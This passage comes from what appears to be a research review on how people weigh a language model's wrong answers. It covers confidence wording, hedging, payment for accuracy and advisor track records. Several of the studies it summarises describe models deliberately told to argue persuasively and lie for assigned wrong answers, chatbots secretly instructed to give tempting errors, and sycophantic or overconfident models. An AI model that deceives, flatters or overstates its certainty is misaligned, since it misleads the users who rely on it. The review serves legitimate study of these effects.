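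People moved toward the model's guess whether it was right or wrong, but they moved further when it was right. The average log-odds shift was 1.51 for correct guesses (95% confidence interval 1.39 to 1.63) and 0.80 for wrong ones (0.57 to 1.02). For someone who began at 50%, these shifts would raise the probability they gave the model's guess to 82% and 69%, respectively. People could evidently tell right guesses from wrong ones to some extent, but they still found a typical wrong guess considerably more believable after talking to the model.

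The figure for wrong guesses may understate how persuasive a consistent error would be. Participants reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the guess was wrong. In 20 of those 72, the model had supported the correct answer during the conversation and hadn't openly contradicted itself later, so those people didn't have to resist an error. In another 40, people noticed contradictions in the model's replies, pieced together the answer from several replies, or both. Looking for contradictions won't work as well against a model that is wrong but consistent.

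Accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it. The model's guesses were right 75% of the time, so people would have done better by copying them. Reading arguments for both options made people more cautious. They moved toward the model's guess by 1.07 on average, compared with 1.60 for people who hadn't read the arguments. Those who had read them were also more accurate when the guess was wrong, although the researchers hadn't planned that comparison.

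Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without them. Only the 69% was significantly below the model's 75%, but the two groups did not differ significantly, so the study doesn't establish that the arguments improved overall accuracy. The probabilities people gave were less accurate with the arguments by one standard measure, the Brier score. Because the model was usually right, trusting it more helped people more often than it hurt them.

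The second study gave people a better chance to catch errors. Over several weeks, 106 British freelancers answered up to 48 questions each. For each one, they stated a probability, read a fixed answer and explanation from GPT-4, stated a new probability, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI. Half also received a list of questions that GPT-4 suggested they look into. GPT-4 chose which answer to defend, so its wrong answers were natural errors. It was right 75% of the time.

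The research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, people's tendency to seek and favour evidence for what they already believe. Someone who confirms three minor claims in an explanation may become surer of its conclusion, even if the mistake is in a fourth. The suggested questions didn't improve accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without.

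Alternatively, GPT-4 may have erred on the questions where the easily found evidence points the wrong way, in which case even an unbiased researcher would have become more confident in the wrong answer. The study included ten people who did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answers, and their overall accuracy was 73%. A larger group is needed to show whether people who research the same questions drift toward the same wrong answers when no AI has suggested them.

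### Talking to the model

Being able to question a chatbot doesn't necessarily help people catch its mistakes. In the conference version of *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people used a chatbot to answer factual questions. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was correct and 5.6 when it was wrong. Long conversations may have confused people, or people may have talked longer about harder questions.

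People may also hold back from challenging an AI. In Tomaino and Jung's experiments, people argued back less and changed their minds more when they thought they were talking to an AI. They discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model instructed to argue against their initial position wrote all the replies, including those that supposedly came from another participant.

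In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than a person, and many explained that it couldn't hold an opinion or that its position was fixed. Tomaino concludes that people see little point in arguing with something whose mind they can't change, and that not defending their own view makes them more open to the other one. The questions had no correct answers and the model argued an assigned side, so the experiments don't show whether people also stop objecting when a chatbot is factually wrong. If they do, they would lose one of the main ways Recchia's participants caught errors.

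The finding may also help explain why Hütter and Fiedler found no difference between human and computer sources. Their participants received numbers and couldn't argue with the source. If the AI label works mainly by discouraging people from arguing back, experimenters who test it only on bare answers could wrongly conclude that the label has no effect.

When people do object to an answer, the model may defend it more strongly than they expect. MIT Sloan reports on a study of Boston Consulting Group employees who tried to check a language model's suggestions for a business case. The model argued more strongly for its answer the harder they challenged it. Other models are sycophantic and give way. A conversation about a wrong answer can therefore end with a stronger case for the error or with a retraction, depending on the model and on whether the judge objects. Researchers who test live conversations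 should record how often judges object and how the model responds, because two models can have the same average WOA for very different reasons.

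## How sure the AI sounds

A model can give the same wrong answer for the same reasons but open with either "I'm certain" or "I'm not sure, but". People tend to follow advisors who sound sure, so some of an error's influence may come from its stated confidence rather than its argument. Experimenters have to decide whether to measure the effect of stated confidence or remove it.

### Confident human advisors

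Sniezek and Van Swol (2001) found that judges followed advisors more closely when the advisors were more confident. But Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, point out that the confident advisors in that work also tended to be right more often, and that advisors earned rewards when the judge was correct. The judges may just have been using good information. To measure the effect of confidence alone, a researcher has to vary it independently of accuracy.

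In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) presented college students with two fictional financial advisors who estimated the chance that stocks would rise. One gave reasonable probabilities and the other was overconfident. In three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident advisor, and they thought he knew more. Price and Stone call this the confidence heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people treat confidence as a sign of knowledge. They did not measure how far people moved toward the advice.

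Sah and colleagues measured both credibility and WOA. In their first experiment, 184 people estimated strangers' weights from photographs. A fictional advisor then gave a ten-pound range and a confidence level, which averaged 95% for some advisors and 30% for others. For the first five photographs, the advisor was either always right or always wrong, and people learned the true weight after each answer.

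Confident advisors were rated more credible than unsure ones when they proved accurate, but less credible when they proved wrong. Accurate advisors received an average rating of 4.00 if confident and 3.67 if unsure, while inaccurate ones received 2.23 if confident and 2.84 if unsure. Confidence had no significant effect on how much people used the advice, measured as weight of advice (WOA). WOA depended on accuracy, at 0.84 for accurate advisors and 0.54 for inaccurate ones.

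The second experiment, with 377 people, varied whether they could find out how accurate the advisor was:

| Feedback on the advisor's accuracy | WOA, confident advisor | WOA, unsure advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Free after every answer | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Available at a small cost | 0.77 | 0.54 |

The difference was statistically significant only when people got no feedback or had to buy it. Without feedback, people gave inaccurate advisors as much weight as accurate ones. When feedback was for sale, 53% of people with an unsure advisor bought it at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. Confidence made people more likely to follow the advice and less likely to check it.

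These WOAs may be somewhat too high, because Sah and colleagues ignored the direction of movement. Someone who starts at 150 pounds, hears 170 and ends at 140 has moved away from the advice, but their formula gives 0.5 instead of −0.5. The results still matter for studies of AI, because researchers who only asked people how credible a model seemed after its errors came to light might conclude that overconfidence backfires. Most users never get that feedback, and without it, confident advisors had much more influence.

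### What readers infer from an AI's answer

When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option, but its wording may not convey the probability of the one it chooses. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared these probabilities with readers' confidence in the answers. In the study, 122 people read answers with the models' ordinary explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct.

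One measure is how often a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities scored 75 to 78%, but readers' confidence scored only 59 to 60%. On multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated how often the models were right. The models' probabilities therefore contained information about their errors that readers did not get from the explanations.

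In a second experiment, with 179 people, the models wrote answers of three lengths, saying they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the shortest versions contained only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". Readers trusted an answer more when the model sounded surer and when the explanation was longer. Longer explanations didn't help them separate right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with no explanation.

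Steyvers and colleagues then selected the trials in which the wording happened to match the model's internal probability. On those trials, readers were better at judging which answers were correct, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Most of them didn't know enough to find a better answer when they doubted the model's. When they overruled it, they were right only 33% of the time.

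These experiments used older models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o), but newer ones can still fail to express their uncertainty. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 on a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and the model has to pick it out. When asked separately for probabilities, the models gave less certain answers as the instructions became vaguer. In conversation, however, each model hedged in fewer than 1% of its turns. GPT-5 asked for clarification most often, but in only 17% of its turns.

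People can also fail to account for a human advisor's doubts. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Ache, Rader and Hütter describe an experiment in which people advised each other on trivia questions. On hard questions, advisors wanted the other person to move about a quarter of the way toward the advisor's answer, but the people they advised moved about halfway.

An AI's certainty can also make people surer of themselves. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated their confidence in their own decisions 0.2 to 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale when the AI's certainty was high. Whether the AI's advice was correct affected their confidence less.

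### Changing the confidence but not the answer

A model can convey confidence through a numerical probability, a verbal hedge, its tone or the length of its answer. An experimenter can vary each without changing the answer, though some are harder to isolate than others.

Confidence is easiest to control when it is stated as a number, because the experimenter can add "I am 95% confident" or "I am 60% confident" to otherwise identical text. The difference in stated confidence is exact, but chatbots rarely volunteer percentages, so the results may not carry over to ordinary use.

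An experimenter can vary verbal hedging by changing a single phrase, but similar phrases can have very different effects. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) measured how often people would rely on an answer depending on the phrase that introduced it. The rate was 0% for "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 92% for "I'm quite sure it's". All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences mean little. But the 40-point gap between "pretty sure" and "quite sure" is a good reason to test phrases on a separate group first.

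A language model can write the phrases that express confidence. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) includes a prompt for generating 50 sentences that give the same answer, ten at each of five levels of confidence. The sentences at the lowest level are meant to decline to answer, so a persuasion experiment would have to leave them out.

The experimenter should write the explanation once and change only the confidence phrase in front of it, because a model that rewrites the whole explanation can change the argument. In one of the physics questions that Steyvers and colleagues used, two carts collide and stick together, and the correct answer is that they then have the same velocity. When told to sound unsure, GPT-3.5 added that the carts might not be moving in the same direction. A reader who trusted this answer less could have been responding to the hedge or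 to the new, mistaken objection.

Tone is harder to isolate, partly because a plain statement isn't neutral. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, note that people tend to rely on answers with no expression of confidence even more than on emphatic ones. Deleting the hedges from a message therefore makes it sound sure. Ibrahim and colleagues add that citations, a structured layout and assertive phrasing can also signal expertise. An experimenter could vary these while keeping every factual claim the same, and ask someone who doesn't know the study's purpose to check that the claims match.

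The effect of wording also depends on the language. Rathi and colleagues showed bilingual people a difficult trivia question and only the beginning of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...", and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People relied on strongly worded replies 66% of the time in English and 79% in Japanese. They also relied on hedged replies more in Japanese than in English. Someone who translates an experiment therefore has to measure again how much people rely on each phrase.

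The effect of length is hard to isolate because a longer explanation usually contains more reasons. Steyvers and colleagues varied both together. To test length alone, an experimenter could pad the short version by restating the question and repeating points already made.

With any method, it helps to ask readers how sure each message sounds, separately from how likely they think it is to be correct. When Poelitz and colleagues added an exact description of the piece the AI had chosen, people's average rating of how likely the choice was to be correct fell from 78 to 67 out of 100, but their rating of how confident the AI sounded stayed at about 86.

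### Whether hedging helps people reject errors

One objection to hedging is that it makes people trust all answers less, including correct ones. Suppose people accept 80% of a model's correct answers and 60% of its wrong ones, and a hedge lowers either rate by 30 percentage points. If the model hedges every answer, the rates fall to 50% and 30%, and the truth advantage, the gap between them, stays at 0.20. If the model is right 90% of the time, people would accept 3 fewer wrong answers and 27 fewer correct ones in every 100 answers.

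Now suppose the model hedges 80% of its wrong answers and 10% of its correct ones. People accept 77% of the correct answers and 36% of the wrong ones, a truth advantage of 0.41. In general:

change in truth advantage = d × (share of wrong answers hedged − share of correct answers hedged)

Here d is the drop in acceptance that a hedge causes, 0.3 in this example. If the AI hedges right and wrong answers equally often, the truth advantage doesn't change, however strongly people react to hedges.

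Earlier results are hard to interpret without this distinction. In 2024, Kim and colleagues compared confident answers with answers that began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". According to Poelitz and colleagues, people accepted the hedged answers less often, with no gain in accuracy. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang write in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) that the phrase reduced reliance when the model was wrong, and that an impersonal version ("there is an uncertainty, but") was less effective. Lower reliance on wrong answers isn't enough to answer the objection, because hedging every answer would also reduce it.

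Poelitz and colleagues tested the objection directly. They showed 210 people recorded conversations from the puzzle task and asked whether they would accept the AI's latest move. People saw one of five versions, and the moves were the same in all of them:

| What people saw | Correct moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 |
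| Message with exact description of the chosen piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 |
| Description, with hedges only on wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 |
| Description, with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 9.9 |
| Original message, with the AI's board visible | 64.8% | 30.1% | 34.7 |

In the third version, the researchers knew which moves were wrong and added hedges to about half of them. Compared with the description alone, this cut acceptance of wrong moves by about 21 points and of correct moves by only 5. Hedging can therefore lower reliance on wrong advice more than on correct advice. The evidence is modest, because only about 42 people saw each version and the drop for wrong moves was barely significant (p = 0.049). No real model could hedge this way, since that would require identifying which of its answers were wrong.

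In the fourth, more realistic version, the researchers added the same hedge whenever the model's own probabilities were spread widely enough over the pieces. Of the moves they hedged, 69% were wrong, compared with about 64% of all the moves in the study, so random hedging would have done nearly as well. Correct moves that received a hedge were accepted 49% of the time, compared with 87% for the same moves with only a description. This version had a smaller truth advantage than the description alone, although the difference wasn't statistically significant.

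The models' uncertainty was a poor guide to their errors, partly because it stayed low for one kind of error. When the researchers added pieces that resembled the right one, the models made many more mistakes but became only slightly less certain. They often gave most of the probability to a single look-alike instead of spreading it over several. People are likely to find such errors especially persuasive because the models have little uncertainty to express.

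Villavicencio and colleagues found a similar problem with displays of uncertainty. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. Everyone saw the same text, and three of the four groups also saw the model's uncertainty about the whole answer, each step of the reasoning or individual words:

| Uncertainty shown for | Agreement, correct answers | Agreement, wrong answers | Difference |
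|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Whole answer | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Each reasoning step | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| Individual words | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.31 |

None of the displays made people significantly better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Marking individual words raised agreement overall, but a similar display lowered the switch rates for both correct and wrong advice in the LSAT experiment by Bo and colleagues. Showing uncertainty for each reasoning step made people less likely to open the linked sources or search the web. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the displays failed to help because models often remain overconfident when wrong. People gave no initial answers, so these figures also include agreement that the model didn't cause.

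*Engaging with AI* (2025) reports a better result, in which showing the AI's confidence led people to follow correct advice more and wrong advice less. The formula allows for both outcomes. Showing confidence helps when the model is less confident in its wrong answers than in its correct ones, so a study of hedging should report how often the model hedged on each.

### Deciding whether to equalize confidence

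If an experiment measures how much harm a model's errors do in the form users see them, the model's confidence is part of what it tests. Stating mistakes with certainty makes a model more dangerous, and rewriting its answers would hide that danger. The same applies to studies of how human ratings shape models, because raters often prefer answers that sound confident.

If the aim is to compare the persuasiveness of two models' arguments, confidence is a confounder, a second difference between the models that could explain the result. The experimenter then has to make both models sound equally sure. The choice can reverse the ranking, as in this invented example of average WOA on wrong answers:

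| | Confidence as each model expresses it | Both reworded to sound moderately sure |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Model B | 0.40 | 0.45 |

Model A normally sounds certain, which adds 0.15 to its WOA, while model B normally hedges, which lowers its WOA by 0.05. As a result, model A's errors mislead users more, even though model B's arguments for its wrong answers are better. Someone choosing a chatbot for the public needs the first column, while the second is for someone worried about what model B could do if a later version stopped hedging.

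Rathi and colleagues measure risk without changing how confident the model naturally sounds. They multiply the share of a model's strongly worded answers that are wrong by the rate at which people rely on strong wording. For GPT-4o, the result is 0.11 × 0.66, or about 7%, in English and 0.15 × 0.79, or about 12%, in Japanese. Because people in their experiment never saw the answers, the calculation assumes that they would rely on strongly worded answers equally often whether right or wrong. A judge-advisor experiment can measure reliance on right and wrong answers separately.

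Equalizing confidence also affects the truth advantage, because it removes a clue that may help people spot errors. Suppose a model hedges more when it is wrong, and its correct and wrong answers have average WOAs of 0.60 and 0.40. After the answers are reworded to sound equally confident, the averages are 0.55 and 0.47, so the truth advantage falls from 0.20 to 0.08. A researcher who tests both versions can therefore attribute 0.12 of the original advantage to how the model expressed confidence and the remaining 0.08 to other differences between its correct and wrong answers.

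Rewording an argument to change how sure it sounds can also change what it claims. "I'm not sure" is easy to remove, but removing "this assumes the patient has no kidney disease" changes the claim, because the phrase is both a hedge and part of the argument. The experimenter should keep caveats of this kind and change only general statements of certainty. The chosen level of confidence may also affect how models compare. A confident tone may help a strong argument much more than a weak one, whose flaws readers can see, so two models that are equally persuasive when both sound doubtful may differ when both sound certain. Testing the arguments at a low and a high level of confidence would show whether the ranking holds.

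## Paying participants for accuracy

A participant who adopts a model's wrong answer may believe it, or may only want to finish the experiment. If participants get a flat fee, copying the advice is the quickest way to finish, and it avoids the awkwardness of turning down help. Many researchers therefore pay for accuracy, which gives participants a reason to check the advice but also a reason to defer to an advisor they think is good.

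Suppose a correct answer earns 20 cents, and a judge believes the model is right 90% of the time. Checking its reasoning for two minutes could raise her chance of the bonus to 95%. The extra 5 percentage points are worth 1 cent, so she will probably accept the answer without checking. If she thought the model was right only half the time, and checking would raise her chance to 80%, the same two minutes would be worth 6 cents. Pay for accuracy therefore mainly encourages people to check advisors they already doubt, and it may do little to protect them from the errors of a model they trust.

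Past experiments don't show a clear effect of paying for accuracy on WOA. In the meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues, payment was related to WOA when considered alone, but not after they accounted for how good the advice seemed and how uncertain the estimates were.

Much larger sums are rare. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (Løhre and Halkjelsvik, 2024) analysed a Norwegian television show in which contestants could win up to about $10,000 by estimating quantities such as how far a cow walks in a day. The 49 contestants asked for advice on 147 estimates and gave it an average weight of 0.58, well above the usual 0.39. The money may have had little to do with this, because the contestants chose when to ask for advice, the questions were hard, and they were on television, often with their advisors in the studio. The advice also came from several people at once, which justifies a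 higher weight.

### What each payment rule encourages

The simplest rule is to pay only for the final answer. A judge who knows advice is coming then loses no money by entering a careless first estimate. Suppose her considered estimate would have been 100 coins, the model's answer is 200 and her final answer is 130. Her WOA should be 0.3, but if she carelessly typed 50 first, it is 80/150, or 0.53.

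On two-option questions, careless first answers can create an apparent truth advantage even when judges ignore the advice. For example, judges might pick their first answer at random, then work out the problem properly and get it right 80% of the time, ignoring the advice. Of those who first disagreed with the advice, 80% would end up agreeing with it when it is correct and 20% when it is wrong, so the truth advantage would appear to be 0.6.

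Paying participants for the accuracy of both their initial and final estimates removes their reason to be careless with either. Gino (2008), in *Do we listen to advice just because we paid for it?*, asked people for the dates of events in US history and paid 40 cents for each initial or final estimate within 10 years of the correct date. But this rule lets people hedge by giving different dates for the two estimates.

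For example, suppose a judge first answers 1945 and the advisor says 1975. She is now sure that the event happened around one of those dates, and she considers 1945 slightly more likely, at 55%. The table compares Gino's rule with one that pays 80 cents for a single answer, chosen at random from the two:

| Final answer | 40 cents for each accurate answer | 80 cents if the randomly chosen answer is accurate |
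|---|---|---|
| Keeps 1945 | 55% chance of 80 cents, otherwise nothing | 55% chance of 80 cents |
| Changes to 1975 | 40 cents for certain | 50% chance of 80 cents |

Under Gino's rule, a cautious judge may prefer the certain 40 cents, even though keeping 1945 earns 44 cents on average. Her WOA would then be 1, although she still believed her own answer was more likely to be right. With the random choice, changing her answer only lowers her chance of being paid, so she has no reason to hedge.

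Choosing which answer to pay for at random has its own drawback, because each answer is unlikely to count. If an experiment has 20 questions with two answers each, and the researcher draws one of the 40 answers and pays $4 if it is accurate, each accurate answer earns an average of 10 cents. Some participants may treat a 1-in-40 chance as zero.

Paying a bonus for any answer within a fixed band around the truth, such as Gino's 10 years, is easy to explain but discourages compromise. If a judge's first answer is 1930 and the advice is 1980, the midpoint of 1955 earns nothing when either of them is within 10 years of the truth. She does better to pick one, although averaging is often the best way to reduce error. A band also gives judges little reason not to round to the advice. Someone who started at 1960, heard 1970 and would have settled on 1968 may type 1970 instead, since two years will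 rarely affect the bonus. Her WOA then rises from 0.8 to 1, and the researcher counts her as having adopted the advice outright. A payment that falls gradually with the size of the error avoids both problems.

Paying for confidence ratings requires more care. The obvious scheme pays a judge in proportion to the probability she gave the correct answer, so that 70% earns 70 cents. But someone who is 70% sure earns only 58 cents on average by saying so (0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30), while claiming to be 100% sure earns 70 cents. A proper scoring rule is one under which people earn the most, on average, by reporting what they really believe. One such rule, closely related to the Brier score, is:

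bonus = $1 × (1 − (1 − p)²)

Here p is the probability the judge gave to the answer that proves correct. If she is 70% sure and says so, she earns 91 cents when right and 51 cents when wrong, or 79 cents on average. If she instead claims to be 100% sure, she earns 70 cents on average.

But the penalty for a small misstatement is tiny. If she believes 70% but says 80%, she loses 1 cent on average. A cautious person may also say 50%, which guarantees 75 cents. If many people shade their ratings toward 50%, the advice will seem to have changed their confidence less than it did. Paying for the ratings both before and after the advice also lets people hedge, so the researcher should pay for only one of them, chosen at random.

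### Paying for the advice

Paying people for accuracy is different from charging them for advice. Charging for advice can raise WOA even when the advice is no better. In Gino's first experiment, 73 students could get another student's estimates for 15 questions, free in one round and for $4 in another. Almost all took the free advice, and 56% bought the paid advice. The average WOA was 0.46 for free advice and 0.72 for paid advice.

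The buyers might have been people who needed more help, so in the second experiment 88 participants received both free and paid advice without a choice. WOA was 0.42 for free advice and 0.62 for paid advice. In the third experiment, a coin toss decided whether people who asked for advice had to pay for it. When the price was $1, WOA was 0.51 for those who paid and 0.38 for those who got the advice free. When the price was $2, it was 0.65 and 0.47.

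Gino attributed the difference to the sunk-cost fallacy, people's tendency to keep using something because they have already spent money on it. Ratings of the advice's accuracy did not explain the difference. These results warrant caution because Gino is the only author, and Many Co-Authors' *Living #136*, a page for information about the source of this paper's data, had no statement from her.

Some independent evidence supports this, at least for expert advice. Sniezek, Schrah and Dalal (2004), in *Improving judgement with prepaid expert advice*, found that judges who committed money to an expert before getting advice used it more and made more accurate estimates. Committing money to a novice had no such effect. This suggests that payment does not always raise WOA, and paying for an expert may also have made the expert seem more valuable.

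Paying the advisor well can make participants less likely to use the advice. In *Ignoring Good Advice* (Ronayne and Sgroi, 2018), 1,503 people completed tasks and could then submit either their own score or that of an advisor who had scored higher. They were less likely to use the advisor's score when the advisor was relatively highly paid, which the researchers explain partly by envy. About 25% of the time, participants submitted their own score and lost money as a result, so a financial reward for using good advice doesn't guarantee that people will use it.

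In a study of AI errors, it is safest to give participants the model's answers for free. If they pay, a high WOA may reflect the price of the advice as well as its content. A researcher who wants to know whether paying subscribers trust a chatbot's mistakes more should test the effect of price separately.

### Right and wrong answers from a chatbot

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested whether paying people for accuracy helps them resist a model's errors. They call adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender". Participants solved seven problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

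In the first experiment, 359 people took the test in a laboratory, and 238 of them could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, next to each question. The chatbot had hidden instructions to give the correct answer on some randomly chosen questions and the tempting wrong answer on the others, with a short explanation either way. Participants could ignore the chatbot, and they consulted it on slightly more than half the questions.

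People without the chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with it got 71.0% right when the chatbot was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. Access also raised people's confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they gave its answer 79.8% of the time. Many people would have chosen those wrong answers anyway, and nobody gave an initial answer, so we can't treat this as the rate at which people switched. We can roughly correct for this using the drop in accuracy. Access to a wrong chatbot lowered accuracy by 14.3 points, but people consulted it on only 52.8% of those questions. If accuracy was unaffected on the rest, it fell by about 27 points where people consulted the chatbot. If they would otherwise have been right 45.8% of the time, they lost about 59% of their correct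 answers, so the errors were still very persuasive, but less so than the 79.8% figure would imply.

Adopting a wrong answer doesn't prove that someone stopped thinking. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better source can be sensible, and participants who knew that chatbots are usually right had no warning that this one would be wrong half the time.

In a later experiment, 450 online participants either worked as before or received 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer. The second group also learned immediately whether each answer was right. Everyone had one question without the chatbot, which served as a baseline:

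| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Accuracy when the chatbot was correct | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Accuracy when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Wrong answers rejected after consulting the chatbot | 20.0% | 42.3% |

The bonus and feedback more than doubled the rate at which people rejected wrong answers, without making them reject more correct ones. But people also became much better at solving the problems alone, and someone who knows the right answer will naturally reject a wrong one. Compared with the baseline, wrong chatbot answers lowered accuracy by 11.7 points without the incentives and 18.7 points with them, or 28% and 29% of the answers each group would otherwise have got right. By this measure, the incentives made people more accurate but no more resistant to the chatbot's errors. The comparison is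 imprecise because each person answered only one baseline question.

The experiment also can't show the effect of pay alone. The bonus may have made people work harder, while the feedback taught them that the chatbot was often wrong. To separate these effects, a researcher would need four groups: one with only the bonus, one with only the feedback, one with both and one with neither.

### Real money without a correct answer

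Researchers can also use financial stakes to check whether people act on the trust they express. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people to decide how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. The researchers promised to carry out the winner's decision.

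People rated the AI advisor as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human one. On a seven-point scale of how convincing the advice was, the AI averaged 5.0 and the human 3.5. Yet donations did not differ significantly, averaging £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. A researcher who had asked only for ratings would probably have concluded that the AI was more persuasive.

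The AI advice may still have had a small effect, since a study of this size could easily miss a difference of a few pounds. The advice may also have been too agreeable to change anyone's decision much. When the researchers asked the model directly how to split the money, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. When it suggested an amount in conversation, the average was about £37, almost the same as the human advisors' £36. By one measure, 87% of the AI advisors affirmed what the person planned to do, compared with 47% of the human ones.

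The study is only partly relevant to errors because there is no correct amount to donate. A participant who goes from £20 to £40 has moved toward the advice, but she hasn't become more or less accurate, so the study can't measure a truth advantage for the AI. The money also made generosity costly, so someone may have kept it despite finding the AI's argument convincing. With a bonus for accuracy, participants gain nothing by keeping an answer they now believe is wrong.

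### Outside help, time limits and guessing the purpose

Paying participants for accuracy makes them more tempted to look up answers. Online participants can easily search for a historical date or paste the question into another chatbot. If they do this before giving their initial answer, the experiment compares the tested model's answer with that of a search engine or another AI, rather than with the participant's own judgment. Suppose 20% of participants use another AI and never switch, while the rest adopt the model's wrong answer half the time. The measured switch rate is then 40%, compared with 50% among people working alone, so the experiment understates how persuasive the model's errors are to them.

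Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use outside aids and allowed only desktop and laptop computers, but it's hard to tell who obeyed. Their laboratory sessions, in private cubicles on standard equipment, gave them more control. Maier and colleagues screened participants with attention checks and a test for bots. These help against automated or careless responses but wouldn't stop an attentive person from consulting a chatbot. It may help to ask participants at the end whether they used outside help, promising that the answer won't affect their payment. If ordinary users would look things up, the researcher could instead allow searching and record it.

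A short time limit makes cheating harder but changes how people think. In another of Shaw and Nave's experiments, with 485 people, a 30-second limit lowered accuracy without the chatbot from 46.9% to 32.6%, partly because running out of time counted as a wrong answer. People who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about as often with the limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%), but followed its correct answers less often (67.4% instead of 80.3%). The limit may therefore have made them worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones, although this effect was not statistically significant.

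Participants may also guess what the researcher is looking for and act accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. Someone who sees advice and then gets the same question again may infer that she is supposed to change her answer, or may suspect a trap and refuse to change it. Participants are often suspicious even when researchers don't deceive them. Maier and colleagues told participants truthfully whether they would be talking to a person or an AI, but only 64% of those who talked to a person believed it. In Shaw and Nave's experiment with a bonus, the feedback may have revealed that the study was about catching the chatbot's mistakes.

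Paying for accuracy reduces demand effects when participants would lose money by pleasing the researcher, but it does little when they have no idea which answer is right. Asking people at the end what they thought the study was about identifies some who guessed, though the question can also prompt a guess. A more direct test is to tell one random group that the researchers expect people to change their answers and another that they expect people to keep them. If WOA is nearly the same in both groups, demand effects are probably small. If it is 0.5 in the first group and 0.3 in the second, a result of 0.4 in the main experiment could be due in good part to participants' guesses about what the researcher wanted.

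## Feedback and the advisor's track record

When participants learn the correct answer after each question, they also learn whether the advisor was right. A participant who has seen the advisor be wrong three times may reject its fourth answer without weighing the argument, so her response depends on the advisor's track record as well as on how persuasive the error is. Jones and colleagues compared people who got this feedback with people who didn't. Of existing work, their four experiments come closest to directly measuring how strongly a language model's wrong answers persuade people.

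### Four questions to build a record and a fifth to test it

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. The researchers chose questions that people tend to get wrong, such as which way a helium balloon moves inside a car that accelerates forward (it moves forward). In the first experiment, initial accuracy was 49%, about the same as guessing.

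Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, for up to five minutes per question, and answered them again. The researchers gave the advisor an answer to defend on each question, told it to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to lie, so every wrong answer it defended was one it had been assigned. Participants knew only that they were talking to "an advisor" that might not always be correct.

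The first four questions gave the advisor a track record. Depending on the group, it argued for the correct answer on all four, on two or on none. On the fifth question, it always disputed the participant's initial answer, and the main result is the share of participants who switched. In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the participant had been very unsure about, and the advisor was right for about half the participants.

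### Results with and without feedback

In the first experiment, 123 students saw the correct answer after each conversation. In the second, 128 students did not.

| Advisor's record on the first four questions | Switch rate on the fifth, with feedback | Switch rate on the fifth, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Half right | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Without feedback, an advisor that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times. Feedback made people more wary of the always-wrong advisor, but 61% still switched to its answer. They had been so unsure that we would expect about 40% to switch by chance.

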